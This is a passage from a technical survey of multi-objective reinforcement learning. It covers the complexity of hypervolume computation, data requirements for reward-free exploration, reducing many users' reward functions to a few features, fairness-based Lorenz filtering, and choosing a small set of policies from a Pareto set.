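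*Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) states that, assuming the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the exponent of N in the running time of any exact hypervolume algorithm must grow at least in proportion to n.

Bringmann and Friedrich cite a similar bound by Chan, which assumes W[1] ≠ FPT, for the volume of a union of arbitrary boxes. The assumption is roughly that some problems, such as finding c mutually connected nodes in a network, have no algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of the network's size times a factor that depends only on c. ETH implies this assumption, which could hold even if ETH is false. But the standard proof that the exponent for this network problem must grow in proportion to c uses ETH, so the exponent in Chan's bound may need a new proof.

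| Result | Assumption | Status after the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Some approximate Pareto sets must be exponentially large in n | None | Unchanged |
| No polynomial-time check of targets for deterministic stationary policies | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| No exact hypervolume algorithm polynomial in n | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| Lower bound on the running time of WFG | None | Unchanged |
| Exponent of N grows with n for every exact hypervolume algorithm | ETH | Support lost |
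| Chan's bound for unions of boxes | W[1] ≠ FPT | Assumption not refuted, exponent needs checking |

*Approximating the least hypervolume contributor* (2008) makes the stronger claim that exact hypervolume algorithms must take exponential time unless P = NP. This does not follow from #P-hardness, because a running time such as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ is neither polynomial nor exponential. For example, the algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) counts satisfying assignments in less than exponential time, although this counting problem is #P-hard. The algorithm does not speed up hypervolume computation, because Bringmann and Friedrich's proof translates formulas into hypervolumes and not the other way round.

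None of this speeds up any current computation. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory.

### Fronts that stay small

The exponential counts are worst cases, and they depend on how covering the front is defined. For the 100 users with incompatible wishes, covering the front takes more than 10²² policies if every point must have a single policy that nearly matches it. But 100 specialist policies, one per user, include a best policy for every weighted sum of the rewards. Choosing among them at random at the start of each episode, with the right probabilities, reproduces every point on the front exactly.

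The number of possible behaviours can also limit the size of the front. Yang and colleagues' fruit tree task has six objectives and 64 leaves, each holding one fruit. A weight grid with steps of 0.1 would contain 3,003 vectors, but there are only 64 fruits to find. Scoring each fruit on 1,000 nutrients instead of six would not increase that number. A walking robot can move in endlessly many ways, so this limit does not apply to it.

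Hypervolume algorithms can also run faster on typical inputs than in the worst case. *Parameterized Average-case Complexity of the Hypervolume Indicator* (Bringmann and Friedrich, 2013) shows that on random sets of N points, the exponent of N in the running time need not grow with the number of objectives, n. A separate factor that depends on n may still be very large.

Ivanov and Ben-Porat's largest test is far from the worst case because its 1,000 users differ only in the speed they want. A front for that many users could in principle have 999 dimensions. In this test, 101 policies at evenly spaced speeds would be enough for every user's robot to miss the desired speed by at most a tenth of the error that reduces the reward to zero.

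## What does each added reward function cost, and how many have been handled?

An algorithm has to collect experience, compute rewards, estimate values, train policies and compare the results. The work these steps require grows with n at very different rates, so a large Pareto front does not make every step demanding.

### One transition can serve every user

In the speed tasks of Ivanov and Ben-Porat, each user's reward is computed from the robot's speed and that user's target. The robot's next state doesn't depend on which user's reward is computed, so one simulated step yields a reward for all 1,000 users. They trained each policy on 2 million transitions, whether there were 100 users or 1,000. Their largest test had 50 policies and used 100 million transitions. Training a separate policy for each of the 1,000 users at the same rate would have taken 2 billion transitions.

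Scoring those 100 million transitions for 1,000 users takes 100 billion reward calculations. A processor that evaluates a billion simple formulas per second would finish in under two minutes. If each reward came from a neural network that took a millisecond to run, one processor would need about three years. Reward evaluation therefore takes negligible computing time for target speeds but could take a lot for language models.

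The work of value estimation also grows in proportion to n, but each reward function adds little. Ivanov and Ben-Porat's value network has one output per user. If it predicted only the total for a policy's current users, its target would change whenever a user switched policies. With 64 units in the last hidden layer, 1,000 outputs need about 65,000 parameters, which is small for a neural network. The algorithm then adds up the users' estimates, so each policy still needs only one gradient. Munn and colleagues point out that other methods have to optimise such vector-valued estimates repeatedly or solve constrained sub-problems, which takes a lot of computation when there are many objectives.

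Shared data helps a user only if it includes behaviour that user wants. On the half-cheetah robot, one of Ivanov and Ben-Porat's algorithms did not clearly assign the users with the highest target speeds to a policy, probably because no policy ran fast enough to earn them much reward.

### Exploring before the rewards are known

One remedy is to explore the whole environment before introducing the reward functions. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) proved that a single dataset collected this way can serve any number of reward functions. The setting has S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1.

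For each state and time step, the algorithm sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and uses an ordinary single-objective method to learn policies that reach that state then. It then runs policies drawn at random from this set and records the episodes. It estimates the transition probabilities from these records and uses the estimated model to compute a policy for each real reward function. The algorithm can neglect states that are almost impossible to reach, because they hardly affect any policy's return. With 100 states, ten steps and an allowed error ε of 0.1, these are the states that no policy reaches more than once in 200,000 episodes on average.

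Up to logarithmic factors, the number of episodes needed is of order

$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H^7 S^4 A}{\varepsilon}$$

The bound does not depend on the number of reward functions, and it holds even if someone chooses new reward functions after seeing earlier results. Its second term is larger than the first unless ε is below $1/(S^2H^2)$, which is one in a million for 100 states and ten steps, although Jin and colleagues call that term lower-order. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists later algorithms that reduced the dependence on H.

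The factor S² cannot be removed, because Jin and colleagues proved that any such method needs at least on the order of $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Learning for one known reward function takes about $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$, so preparing for every possible reward function takes about S times as much data as preparing for one.

### How the data requirement depends on n

A designer usually knows more than that. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, assume n known reward functions and require a near-optimal policy for every weighted sum of them. The learner explores without knowing the weights, favouring states and actions it has tried least often. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of

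$$\frac{\min\{n, S\}\, H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. No method can do better by more than a factor of H and logarithms. The dependence on n stops at S because planning requires the average value of the next state, and a table of state values has only S entries. Errors in the estimated transitions therefore matter in at most S independent directions, however many reward functions there are.

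They also study a learner that receives new weights before each episode, possibly from an adversary. Its regret is the total shortfall, over K episodes, from the best policy for each episode's weights. Their algorithm keeps this to the order of

$$\sqrt{\min\{n,S\}\, H^2 S A K}$$

up to logarithms, which is also the best possible rate. The average shortfall per episode thus shrinks as K grows. With 100 states, going from 3 to 1,000 reward functions multiplies the bound by about six. In their simulation, the single policy that was best in hindsight had regret that kept growing in proportion to K. The results also hold for other scalarizations, provided that the output is bounded and changes smoothly enough with the weights.

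If the learner only has to serve n fixed reward functions one at a time, n matters even less. In *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) give an upper bound on the data needed that grows with log n, and prove that this growth is unavoidable when the learner sees only sampled rewards. Wu and colleagues report an error in the proof of the upper bound and say that fixing it would add a factor of S. They derive their own log n bound without that factor. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) matches the data requirement for a single reward function, up to logarithmic factors, if n is at most polynomial in S, A and H.

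The table compares these data requirements with that of one known reward function, leaving out constants, powers of H and other logarithms.

| What the data must support | Multiple of the data for one reward function | 100 states, n = 3 | 100 states, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n separate training runs | n | 3 | 1,000 |
| Every weighted sum of n reward functions | min{n, S} | 3 | 100 |
| n fixed reward functions | log n | 1.1 | 6.9 |
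| Every possible reward function | S | 100 | 100 |

If each user had their own policy, the third row would apply. If the number of policies is capped, each policy serves a group of users, and the group's combined reward is a weighted sum. Nobody knows the groups in advance, so the second row is the safer guide. Wang's bound for every weighted sum grows only with log n. This does not strictly contradict the lower bound of Wu and colleagues, because Wang's learner can sample a next state for any state and action.

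### When the states cannot be listed

All the bounds so far assume a finite set of states that the learner can visit repeatedly. The simulated ant robot in Liu and colleagues' experiments has a state of 105 continuous numbers. Dividing each into ten levels would give 10¹⁰⁵ states, so a cap at S and any bound with S as a factor are useless there.

Some theory replaces the states with a smaller number of features. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites a bound of order $m^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, for a particular linear model with m features. The robots' episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so if ε is a tenth of the largest possible return, $H^6/\varepsilon^2$ is 10¹⁴ episodes before multiplying by $m^3$. The bound shows that the data need not grow with n, but it is far too large to use for planning an experiment.

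Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tried the idea with neural networks. They start from an existing reward-free method that learns two networks, F and B, and represents a reward function R by a short vector z:

$$z = \mathbb{E}\left[B(s,a)\,R(s,a)\right], \qquad Q(s,a,z) = F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

The average is over stored transitions, and the policy takes the action with the highest Q. A new reward function therefore needs one pass over the stored data and no further training.

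This method did worse than existing multi-objective algorithms when used unchanged, probably because it focused on states that mattered little for the actual objectives. Chen and colleagues therefore guide exploration with random weighted sums of the real rewards and train the networks on those rewards too. Their version beat the multi-objective methods they compared it with on several standard tasks, with a larger advantage when training used few weight vectors.

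The length of z still limits how many independent reward functions the network can represent. Because z is a linear function of the reward, a network with 50 numbers in z cannot distinguish all combinations of more than 50 independent reward functions. This is a problem if 1,000 users have unrelated rewards, but not if their rewards are combinations of a few features.

### The cost of training and comparing policies

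Reward-free exploration saves data, but the designer still has to compute a policy for each reward function or weight vector. This takes little time in a small problem. With 100 states, four actions and 50 steps, standard planning takes about 2 million multiplications per reward function, or 2 billion for 1,000 reward functions. With neural networks, each separate policy usually needs its own training run, and the number of runs depends on how much of the front the designer wants to cover.

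Faster simulators shorten each run. *MO-Playground* (2026) simulates thousands of robots in parallel on GPUs and approximates Pareto sets within minutes, 26 to 271 times faster than older methods on CPUs. But if each extra objective requires ten times as many policies, even a 271-fold speed-up allows only two more objectives in the same running time.

Choosing which policy to train next can also become slow. According to Liu and colleagues' analysis, PGMORL needs on the order of $KN^{n-2}$ steps to make this choice, where n is the number of objectives, K the number of extension steps and N the number of policies it extends. With N = 6, going from three objectives to nine multiplies this by 46,656. Their own method, C-MORL, takes on the order of $nKN$ steps, so the same change triples the number of steps.

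That growth is linear because N is fixed in advance, but N policies may not cover a larger front as well. C-MORL extends each selected policy once per objective, so six policies and 1,000 objectives would require 6,000 constrained training runs per round, each with 999 constraints.

For users whose rewards are simple formulas, the main limit is the computation needed to train many policies and, in methods like PGMORL, to choose them. Capping the number of policies at k removes most of this computation if the algorithm trains only those k, but not if it has to approximate the front first.

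### How many objectives have researchers tried?

Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most benchmarks have two to four objectives. Eight of the ten benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used are in that range, and the other two have six and nine objectives. The table gives the objective counts for some of the methods that approximate a front.

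| Work | Objectives | Task with the most objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Luo (PA2D-MORL) | 2–3 | Simulated robot |
| Lee and colleagues (MAESTRO) | 2–3 | Language model |
| Yang and colleagues (envelope Q-learning) | up to 6 | Fruit tree |
| Kubo and colleagues (CMDPI) | 2–6 | Fruit tree |
| *MO-Playground* | up to 6 | Humanoid robot |
| Reymond and colleagues (Pareto Conditioned Networks) | 2–9 | Walkroom grid |
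| Liu and colleagues (C-MORL) | 2–9 | Building heating |
| Zhao and colleagues (MPFT) | 2–9 | Building heating, with a reduced version |
| Park and Sung | 5 and 16 | Traffic light, after reduction to four rewards |

Most work on language models uses only a few reward functions. In *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) train agents on two objectives, accuracy and economical use of tools. Kim and colleagues use up to 19 reward dimensions in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, but they look for a few policies instead of the whole front.

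Li, Qian and colleagues rank a small group of attempts at the same question by dominance, and give better-ranked attempts more weight in training. They acknowledge that more attempts become non-dominated as objectives are added, but argue that this does not matter for computing time because the groups are small. With many objectives, however, the ranking would often fail to distinguish between attempts. In a group of eight attempts with ten independent objectives, there is at least a 94% chance that no attempt dominates another, in which case all eight share the top rank and only a weighted sum of their rewards separates them.

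### What happens when only n changes

Objective counts from different tasks are weak evidence about scaling, because the tasks differ in much more than their number of objectives. Liu and colleagues' two heating tasks allow a better comparison. The three-objective version has the same building, states and actions as the nine-objective one, but scores all the floors together. Training length was also similar, at 2 million steps for three objectives and 2.5 million for nine.

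All six methods finished with three objectives, but PGMORL, GPI-LS and MORL/D ran out of time with nine. A quarter more data cannot explain the difference, so the extra time must come mainly from other computation. The selection problem is the likely cause for PGMORL. GPI-LS has to find corner weights, which multiply as objectives are added, although it did finish on the six-objective fruit tree.

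CAPQL reached 74% of C-MORL's expected utility with three objectives and 95% with nine, while Q-Pensieve went from 94% to 99%. Liu and colleagues, who report these results, warn that conditioned networks perform poorly as the space of weights grows, but the results don't show this. However, the nine-objective figures come from a coarse weight grid, which may hide poor results.

Reymond and colleagues' Walkroom experiment also varied n, but each objective adds a dimension to the grid, so the environment grows too.

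Park and Sung handled the most reward functions, using a separate waiting-time penalty for each of the 16 lanes controlled by a traffic light. Envelope Q-learning reached a hypervolume of 4.4 × 10⁶¹ with all 16 rewards, compared with 166.9 × 10⁶¹ when it learned from four combined rewards. Hypervolume exaggerates the difference, but it is still large. A single policy would reach the higher hypervolume with a penalty of about 1,100 on every lane, and the lower one with about 2,900. Results with all 16 rewards also varied widely between runs.

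It is less clear that having 16 objectives caused the poor result. On a lunar lander task with five objectives, the same baseline had about an eighth of the hypervolume of the reduced version. If that gap is spread evenly over the objectives, the reduced version was 53% farther from the reference point on each one, compared with 26% for the traffic light, so the baseline was relatively further behind on the task with fewer objectives. Park and Sung did not run the traffic task with four or eight lanes, which would have separated the effect of the number of objectives from the difficulty of the task.

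*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* introduces an environment for planning transport networks in Xi'an and Amsterdam, with an adjustable number of objectives. The paper also notes that Iterated Pareto Referent Optimization, an earlier method with strong theoretical guarantees, performs worse as objectives are added.

### Do existing methods apply only to a few reward functions?

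Ivanov and Ben-Porat's claim fairly describes how researchers had tested these methods by 2024, but it is too strong as a statement about what the methods can do. PGMORL and GPI-LS failed with nine objectives on the building task, but other methods have worked with nine, including Pareto Conditioned Networks, which did so before Ivanov and Ben-Porat published. The experiments in the table provide no direct evidence about whether these methods work with hundreds of reward functions.

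The evidence that their own algorithms scale is also less direct than it looks. They used 100 users for tests with up to ten policies and 1,000 users for the test with 50, so the effect of n can't be separated from the effect of adding policies. The results do show that training with 1,000 reward functions is practical, which nobody has shown for a method that covers a whole front.

However, a designer may not need to cover the whole front. The simplest front method, a sweep over weight vectors, could be run with only the 1,000 vectors that each put all the weight on one user. At 2 million transitions per policy, this would take 2 billion transitions, 20 times as many as Ivanov and Ben-Porat's largest test. It would produce 1,000 candidates from which to choose 50, but none would be trained as a compromise between users. The lack of compromise policies hardly matters in Ivanov and Ben-Porat's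 speed tasks, because a policy trained for one user also suits others with nearby targets. A designer who knew that users differed only in target speed could train just the 101 evenly spaced policies, using about twice as many transitions as Ivanov and Ben-Porat did.

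## When can hundreds of reward functions be reduced to a few?

A problem with many reward functions can be easier than their number suggests. If 1,000 users judge a car only by its speed and smoothness, each with their own balance between the two, then two numbers per policy are enough to work out its value to every user. A designer can treat this as a problem with two objectives instead of 1,000.

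### Why a few features limit the value vectors

A policy influences its returns only through how often it takes each action in each state. With later steps discounted, the visit frequency of policy π for state s and action a is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

Each value is the inner product of these frequencies with one reward function:

$$V_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r_i(s,a)$$

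The frequencies are the same for all n reward functions. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) uses the equivalent formula for long-run average costs to rewrite the problem as a linear programme with several objectives.

Now suppose that every reward function is a combination of d features, $r_i = c_{i1}\phi_1 + \dots + c_{id}\phi_d$. Substituting this into the inner product gives

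$$V_i(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} c_{ij}\, \psi_j(\pi), \qquad \psi_j(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, \phi_j(s,a)$$

Because the coefficients $c_{ij}$ do not depend on the policy, all value vectors lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, however large n is. The same substitution turns any weighted sum of the n values into a weighted sum of the d feature values, so finding the best policy for every weighting only requires searching over weight vectors with d entries.

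A small environment by itself limits how many dimensions the reward functions can span. On Ivanov and Ben-Porat's five-by-five grid, rewards that depend only on the current tile span at most 25 dimensions, even with 1,000 users.

### A thousand passengers and two features

Suppose the car service has 1,000 passengers, and passenger i gives weight $c_i$ to speed and $1 - c_i$ to smoothness. The earlier value vectors, (12, 3) for A, (7, 7) for B and (2, 9) for C, are now each policy's values for speed and smoothness. The table shows each policy's value to four of the passengers.

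| Passenger's weight on speed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 7 | 8.3 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 7 | 6.9 |
| 0.4 | 6.6 | 7 | 6.2 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 7 | 2.7 |

The best policy changes at weights 2/7 and 4/9, as it does for two passengers, so policies A, B and C give all 1,000 passengers their best available value. A weight grid with steps of 0.1 takes 11 training runs instead of 2.9 × 10²³.

The passengers' front can be even smaller than the front for the two features. If all 1,000 weights lie between 0.3 and 0.4, every passenger prefers B to both A and C, so B dominates them.

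### Which reward functions can be dropped

*A Computational Approach to Essential and Nonessential Objective Functions* (Malinowska and Torres, 2007) describes a simple test for redundant objectives in linear problems. If one objective is a combination of the others with no negative coefficients, removing it leaves the Pareto set unchanged, because a policy that is at least as good on the others is also at least as good on their combination. The car service could therefore keep only the reward functions of the two passengers with the highest and lowest weights on speed, and still find the same Pareto set.

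This rule fails when coefficients are negative. In the original two-passenger problem, B at (7, 7) dominates the hesitant policy D at (6, 5). Suppose we add a rival company whose reward is the negative of the sum of the two passengers' rewards. The rival gets −11 from D and −14 from B, so B no longer dominates D. The three reward functions span two dimensions, but dropping the rival would change the Pareto set.

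In *Low-Rank Multi-Objective Linear Programming*, Löhne and Zillmann (2025) solve this by splitting the table of objectives into two factors. They use one to represent each solution as a vector of d numbers, and the other to check whether one solution is at least as good as another on all n objectives. This leaves the Pareto set unchanged, and it substantially reduced computing time in their experiments.

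Objectives can also be redundant without being linear combinations of the others. *Multiobjective Test Problems with Degenerate Pareto Fronts* (2018) states that adding a non-decreasing function of the existing objectives does not change the Pareto set. In reinforcement learning, the added objective's expected return must be a non-decreasing function of the existing expected returns. It is not enough for the rewards at each step to be related this way. Suppose an episode lasts one step and the second reward is the square of the first. A safe action with a reward of 1 has the value vector (1, 1), and an even gamble between 0 and 1.8 has (0.9, 1.62). Neither action dominates the other, although the second reward always rises with the first.

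### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same decomposition to move quickly between tasks. They learn each policy's successor features, which are the expected discounted sums of each feature from a given state and action. An ordinary value-learning algorithm can learn these by treating each feature as a reward. Multiplying a stored policy's successor features by a new task's coefficients then gives that policy's value on the new task, with no further training.

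Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) point out in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* that successor features are the value vector of a problem with d objectives, one for each feature. They use optimistic linear support to choose which feature weights to train on, until the policies form a convex coverage set. That set contains an optimal policy for every reward function that combines the features with non-negative weights. A designer can allow negative weights by adding a negated copy of a feature as another objective.

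Barreto and colleagues tested their method on a sequence of 250 tasks in a building with four rooms. The agent had to reach a goal and collect or avoid three classes of object, whose rewards changed at random from task to task. All 250 reward functions combine the same four features, one for each class of object and one for the goal. The method earned more than twice the average return of an algorithm that reused old policies without successor features. It also did well when it had to learn the features from the first 20 tasks.

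They trained a new policy for each task and did not approximate a front. But a front method could have covered the same 250 tasks with seven objectives: the four features and negated copies of the three object features. Seven is within the range where such methods have worked, so Ivanov and Ben-Porat's claim about "a few reward functions" is better read as a claim about independent reward functions.

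Barreto and colleagues also bound the loss from using policies trained for other tasks. If w holds a new task's coefficients and w′ those of the nearest trained task, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\,\phi_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert w - w'\rVert$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector. For coefficient vectors of length 1, a distance of 0.1 therefore costs at most 20% of the largest conceivable return. To reach this bound, their agent compares the stored policies' predictions in every state and takes the action with the highest one. The result is a new policy, which a regulator would probably want to review separately, but simply giving the user the nearest stored policy satisfies the same bound.

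All this depends on the rewards being linear in the features. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) stresses that the predictions can otherwise be poor. If each approximated reward is off by at most 1% of the largest reward, a user who chooses policies by the approximation loses at most 2% of the largest possible return, because the approximation can overestimate the chosen policy's return and underestimate the best policy's return, each by up to 1% of that maximum.

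### Smooth families with many linear dimensions

Even when users differ in only one number, their reward functions can span many linear dimensions. Suppose a user's reward is 1 at their target speed and falls in a straight line to 0 on either side. Each reward function then has a corner at its user's target speed. If the targets are random, no other function has a corner there, so no linear combination of the others can reproduce it. A thousand such users therefore have 1,000 linearly independent reward functions.

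Approximating the rewards takes fewer dimensions than representing them exactly, but still too many for a Pareto-front method. In Ivanov and Ben-Porat's tests, the reward falls to zero at a distance from the target equal to a twentieth of the range of targets. For a reward of that width, a Fourier calculation that ignores the ends of the range gives about 27 components to capture 99% of the squared reward.

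The shape of the reward matters a great deal here. If users instead lose the square of the error, the reward for target g and speed v is

$$-(v-g)^2 = -v^2 + 2gv - g^2$$

Each user's squared error combines the same three features, v², v and a constant, regardless of the number of users. But switching to squared errors would change the problem. The average target is the single speed that minimizes total squared error, and in Ge and colleagues' example that speed fails every task.

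For peaked rewards, it is better to use the target speeds directly, either as an input to the network or to decide how to space the policies.

### Learning to combine rewards during training

Designers often don't know the features in advance. Park and Sung learn a small set of combined rewards while training the policy. They multiply the vector of n rewards by a matrix with m rows, where m is smaller than n. The matrix's entries are all positive and each row sums to one, so every combined reward is a weighted average of the originals.

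They prove that a policy that maximises a weighted sum of the combined rewards is Pareto optimal for the original ones. If another policy dominated it on the original rewards, that policy would score higher on every combined reward, because each is an average that gives some weight to every original reward. Its weighted sum would then also be higher, contradicting the assumption that the first policy maximises it. The proof assumes that training finds an exact optimum.

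To choose the averages, Park and Sung train a second network to reconstruct all n rewards from the m combined ones. They adjust the matrix and this network together to reduce the squared reconstruction error, using experience the agent already collects. A softmax keeps the matrix entries positive and makes each row sum to one. Meanwhile, Envelope Q-learning learns from the combined rewards.

Park and Sung's largest test was the traffic light with 16 lanes, where the controller chose among four light phases every 20 seconds. They reduced the 16 waiting-time penalties to four rewards and compared their method with three other compression methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the combinations of rewards that vary most, non-negative PCA does the same without negative coefficients, and an autoencoder compresses the rewards with a neural network.

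| Rewards used for training | Hypervolume (× 10⁶¹) | Sparsity (× 10⁵) | Expected utility (× 10³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 4.4 | 1,842 | −3.4 |
| PCA | 0 | 3,837 | −35.1 |
| Autoencoder | 0.007 | 7,834 | −16.1 |
| Non-negative PCA | 19.4 | 34.2 | −4.4 |
| Learned positive averages | 166.9 | 2.3 | −2.0 |

The positive averages did best on every measure, but the size of their lead varies. Moving the reference point from a penalty of 10,000 per lane to 40,000 cuts the hypervolume advantage over training on all 16 rewards from 38-fold to 1.8-fold. The gap in expected utility is about half the variation between the baseline's runs.

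When Park and Sung allowed negative entries in the matrix, hypervolume fell to zero, probably because a controller can then raise a combined reward by making some lanes wait longer. When they kept the entries positive but dropped the rule that each row sums to one, hypervolume fell to 46.8.

The best non-negative PCA runs had collapsed to copies of a single combined reward, but they still had four times the hypervolume of training on all 16 rewards. Two learned averages did nearly as well as four, with a hypervolume of 1.4 × 10⁶³ against 1.7 × 10⁶³, and ten did worse, at 1.1 × 10⁶³. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving Q-learning an easier problem, and less from covering more trade-offs. A comparison with a fixed set of averages, such as one per road, would have been useful.

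The theorem guarantees that the policies found after the reduction are Pareto optimal, but the reduction can also exclude many other Pareto optimal policies, including some that users want. For example, three rewards might be reduced to two averages, with weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The second reward then always has a weight of 0.1, however the designer weights the two averages, so the search never optimizes for someone who cares mainly about that reward.

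Users with extreme preferences lose the most. In the example with 1,000 passengers, suppose one average puts a weight of 0.7 on speed and the other 0.3. Training on them can produce A and B but never C, which is best only when the weight on speed is below 2/7. Park and Sung also leave open how to translate a user's preferences over the original rewards into weights for the combined ones.

### Keeping only the fair trade-offs

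*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* keeps all n objectives and discards policies that distribute value unfairly. To compare two policies by Lorenz dominance, we sort each policy's value vector from smallest to largest and compute its running totals. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its running totals are at least as high at every position and higher in at least one.

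For the original two passengers, A's values of 12 and 3 become the running totals (3, 15). B has (7, 14) and C has (2, 11). Both A and B Lorenz-dominate C, although C is on the Pareto front. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has the higher total and B gives the worse-off passenger more.

With many users, the Lorenz front can be much smaller than the Pareto front. For the 100 users with incompatible wishes, approximating the Pareto front within 10% takes more than 10²² policies. The Lorenz front is a single point, because the users' values add up to at most 1 under any policy, so the policy that gives everyone 0.01 Lorenz-dominates every policy with a different value vector.

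A parameter λ between 0 and 1 relaxes the rule. The method then compares the vectors

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{sorted}(V) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{totals}(V)$$

At λ = 0 this is ordinary Lorenz dominance, and at λ = 1 it compares only the sorted values. For example, if two policies have values (9, 3) and (5, 8), neither dominates at λ = 1. For λ of 0.5 or less, the second dominates, because its higher value for the worse-off user outweighs its lower maximum. Raising λ can only add policies to the front, which always stays within the Pareto front.

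The learning algorithm, Lorenz Conditioned Networks (LCN), adapts Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), which learn to reproduce returns from their own past episodes. LCN keeps episodes whose returns are close to the Lorenz front instead of the Pareto front. One variant, LCN-Redist, keeps the episodes closest to a single reference point. To calculate this point, it takes the return with the highest total and divides that total equally among the objectives.

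In the experiments, an agent plans a new public transport line on a map of Xi'an or Amsterdam. Each city's neighbourhoods are divided into two to ten groups by house price, and each group's reward is the share of its travel demand that the line serves. The table gives normalised results for Xi'an. Sen welfare is the total value multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.

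| Groups | Hypervolume, PCN | Hypervolume, LCN | Expected utility, PCN | Expected utility, LCN | Sen welfare, PCN | Sen welfare, LCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

LCN's advantage on Sen welfare is unsurprising, since LCN is designed to optimize something similar. More surprisingly, with ten groups it also did better on the two measures that don't reward fairness. PCN's set of policies grew from fewer than ten with three groups to more than sixty with ten, while LCN's stayed below ten, so PCN had many more trade-offs to learn from the same 30,000 training steps. However, the tuning allowed at most 100 stored episodes, and a larger store might have helped PCN.

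The Amsterdam results are less clear. All methods had a hypervolume of zero with five or more groups, and PCN had higher expected utility than LCN with up to seven groups. LCN-Redist reached an expected utility of 0.92 with ten groups in both cities, far above PCN's, but in Xi'an its set of policies grew almost as large as PCN's.

Lorenz dominance requires a value judgement that Pareto dominance does not, because it treats all objectives as interchangeable and measured on the same scale, and counts a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off objective as an improvement. These assumptions are reasonable for neighbourhoods' access to transport, but they make little sense for a reservoir's energy output and flood risk. Lorenz dominance also doesn't rule out every unequal policy. A policy with returns of (8, 0) stays on the front alongside one with returns of (3, 4) because its total is higher.

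A Lorenz filter also fits poorly with a cap of k policies. The best pair for the car service is A and C, one for each passenger, but the filter would discard C before the selection began. For the 100 incompatible users, it would discard every specialist policy and keep only the one that gives everyone 0.01. Testing each policy for fairness is right when everyone has to share it, but can be harmful when users can have different policies.

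### Testing for low dimension before training

A designer can check for low linear dimension with little computation. The designer collects transitions from varied policies and computes all n rewards for each transition. With 10,000 transitions and 1,000 reward functions, the resulting table has 10 million numbers. The designer then rescales the rewards to comparable sizes, subtracts their averages, and uses a singular value decomposition to find how many components explain most of the variation. Park and Sung recommend making a similar estimate during early exploration to choose the number of combined rewards, and report that it worked well in their experiments.

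The data must include the behaviour that users want. If the robot has never run fast, every user with a high target speed has a reward of zero on every transition, and the table appears to have fewer dimensions than it should. It helps to train policies for a few very different users first and add their transitions to the data.

An average error can also hide a user with unusual preferences. If 999 users share two features and one user wants something unrelated, that user accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation, so the two features would meet a 99% threshold without capturing that user's preferences. The designer should look at the largest error for any user, especially under the egalitarian objective. A good check is to fit the features on some users and predict the rewards of the rest.

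The components show how many dimensions there are, but they can have negative coefficients, so they are not safe to use directly as new objectives. The designer can turn them into averages with positive weights, or train on the features and compare policies by all n predicted values.

Even if the test finds many dimensions, the users may still form a smooth family. The designer can check this by training policies for a few users and evaluating each policy on every user's reward function. If each policy also works well for users with similar targets, a few numbers describing each user may be enough to decide which policies to train.

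## How should k policies be selected from a Pareto set?

Selecting from a Pareto set needs no further training. The designer runs each candidate policy for enough episodes to estimate its value to every user, and records the estimates in a table with one row per candidate and one column per user's reward function. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 users, the table has a million entries. The designer then chooses k rows. The result can be poor because the selection rule led to a bad choice or because the candidates did not include the right policies.

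### Why some best set lies in the Pareto set

At least one best set of k policies consists entirely of Pareto optimal policies, whether the designer maximizes the sum or the minimum over users. If some other policy dominates a member of a set, the designer can replace that member with the policy that dominates it. The member's users then get at least as much as before, and everyone else can keep the policy they had, so neither the sum nor the minimum falls. Starting from a best set, the designer can repeat this swap until every member is Pareto optimal. If two members end up with the same replacement, any other Pareto optimal policy can fill the free place.

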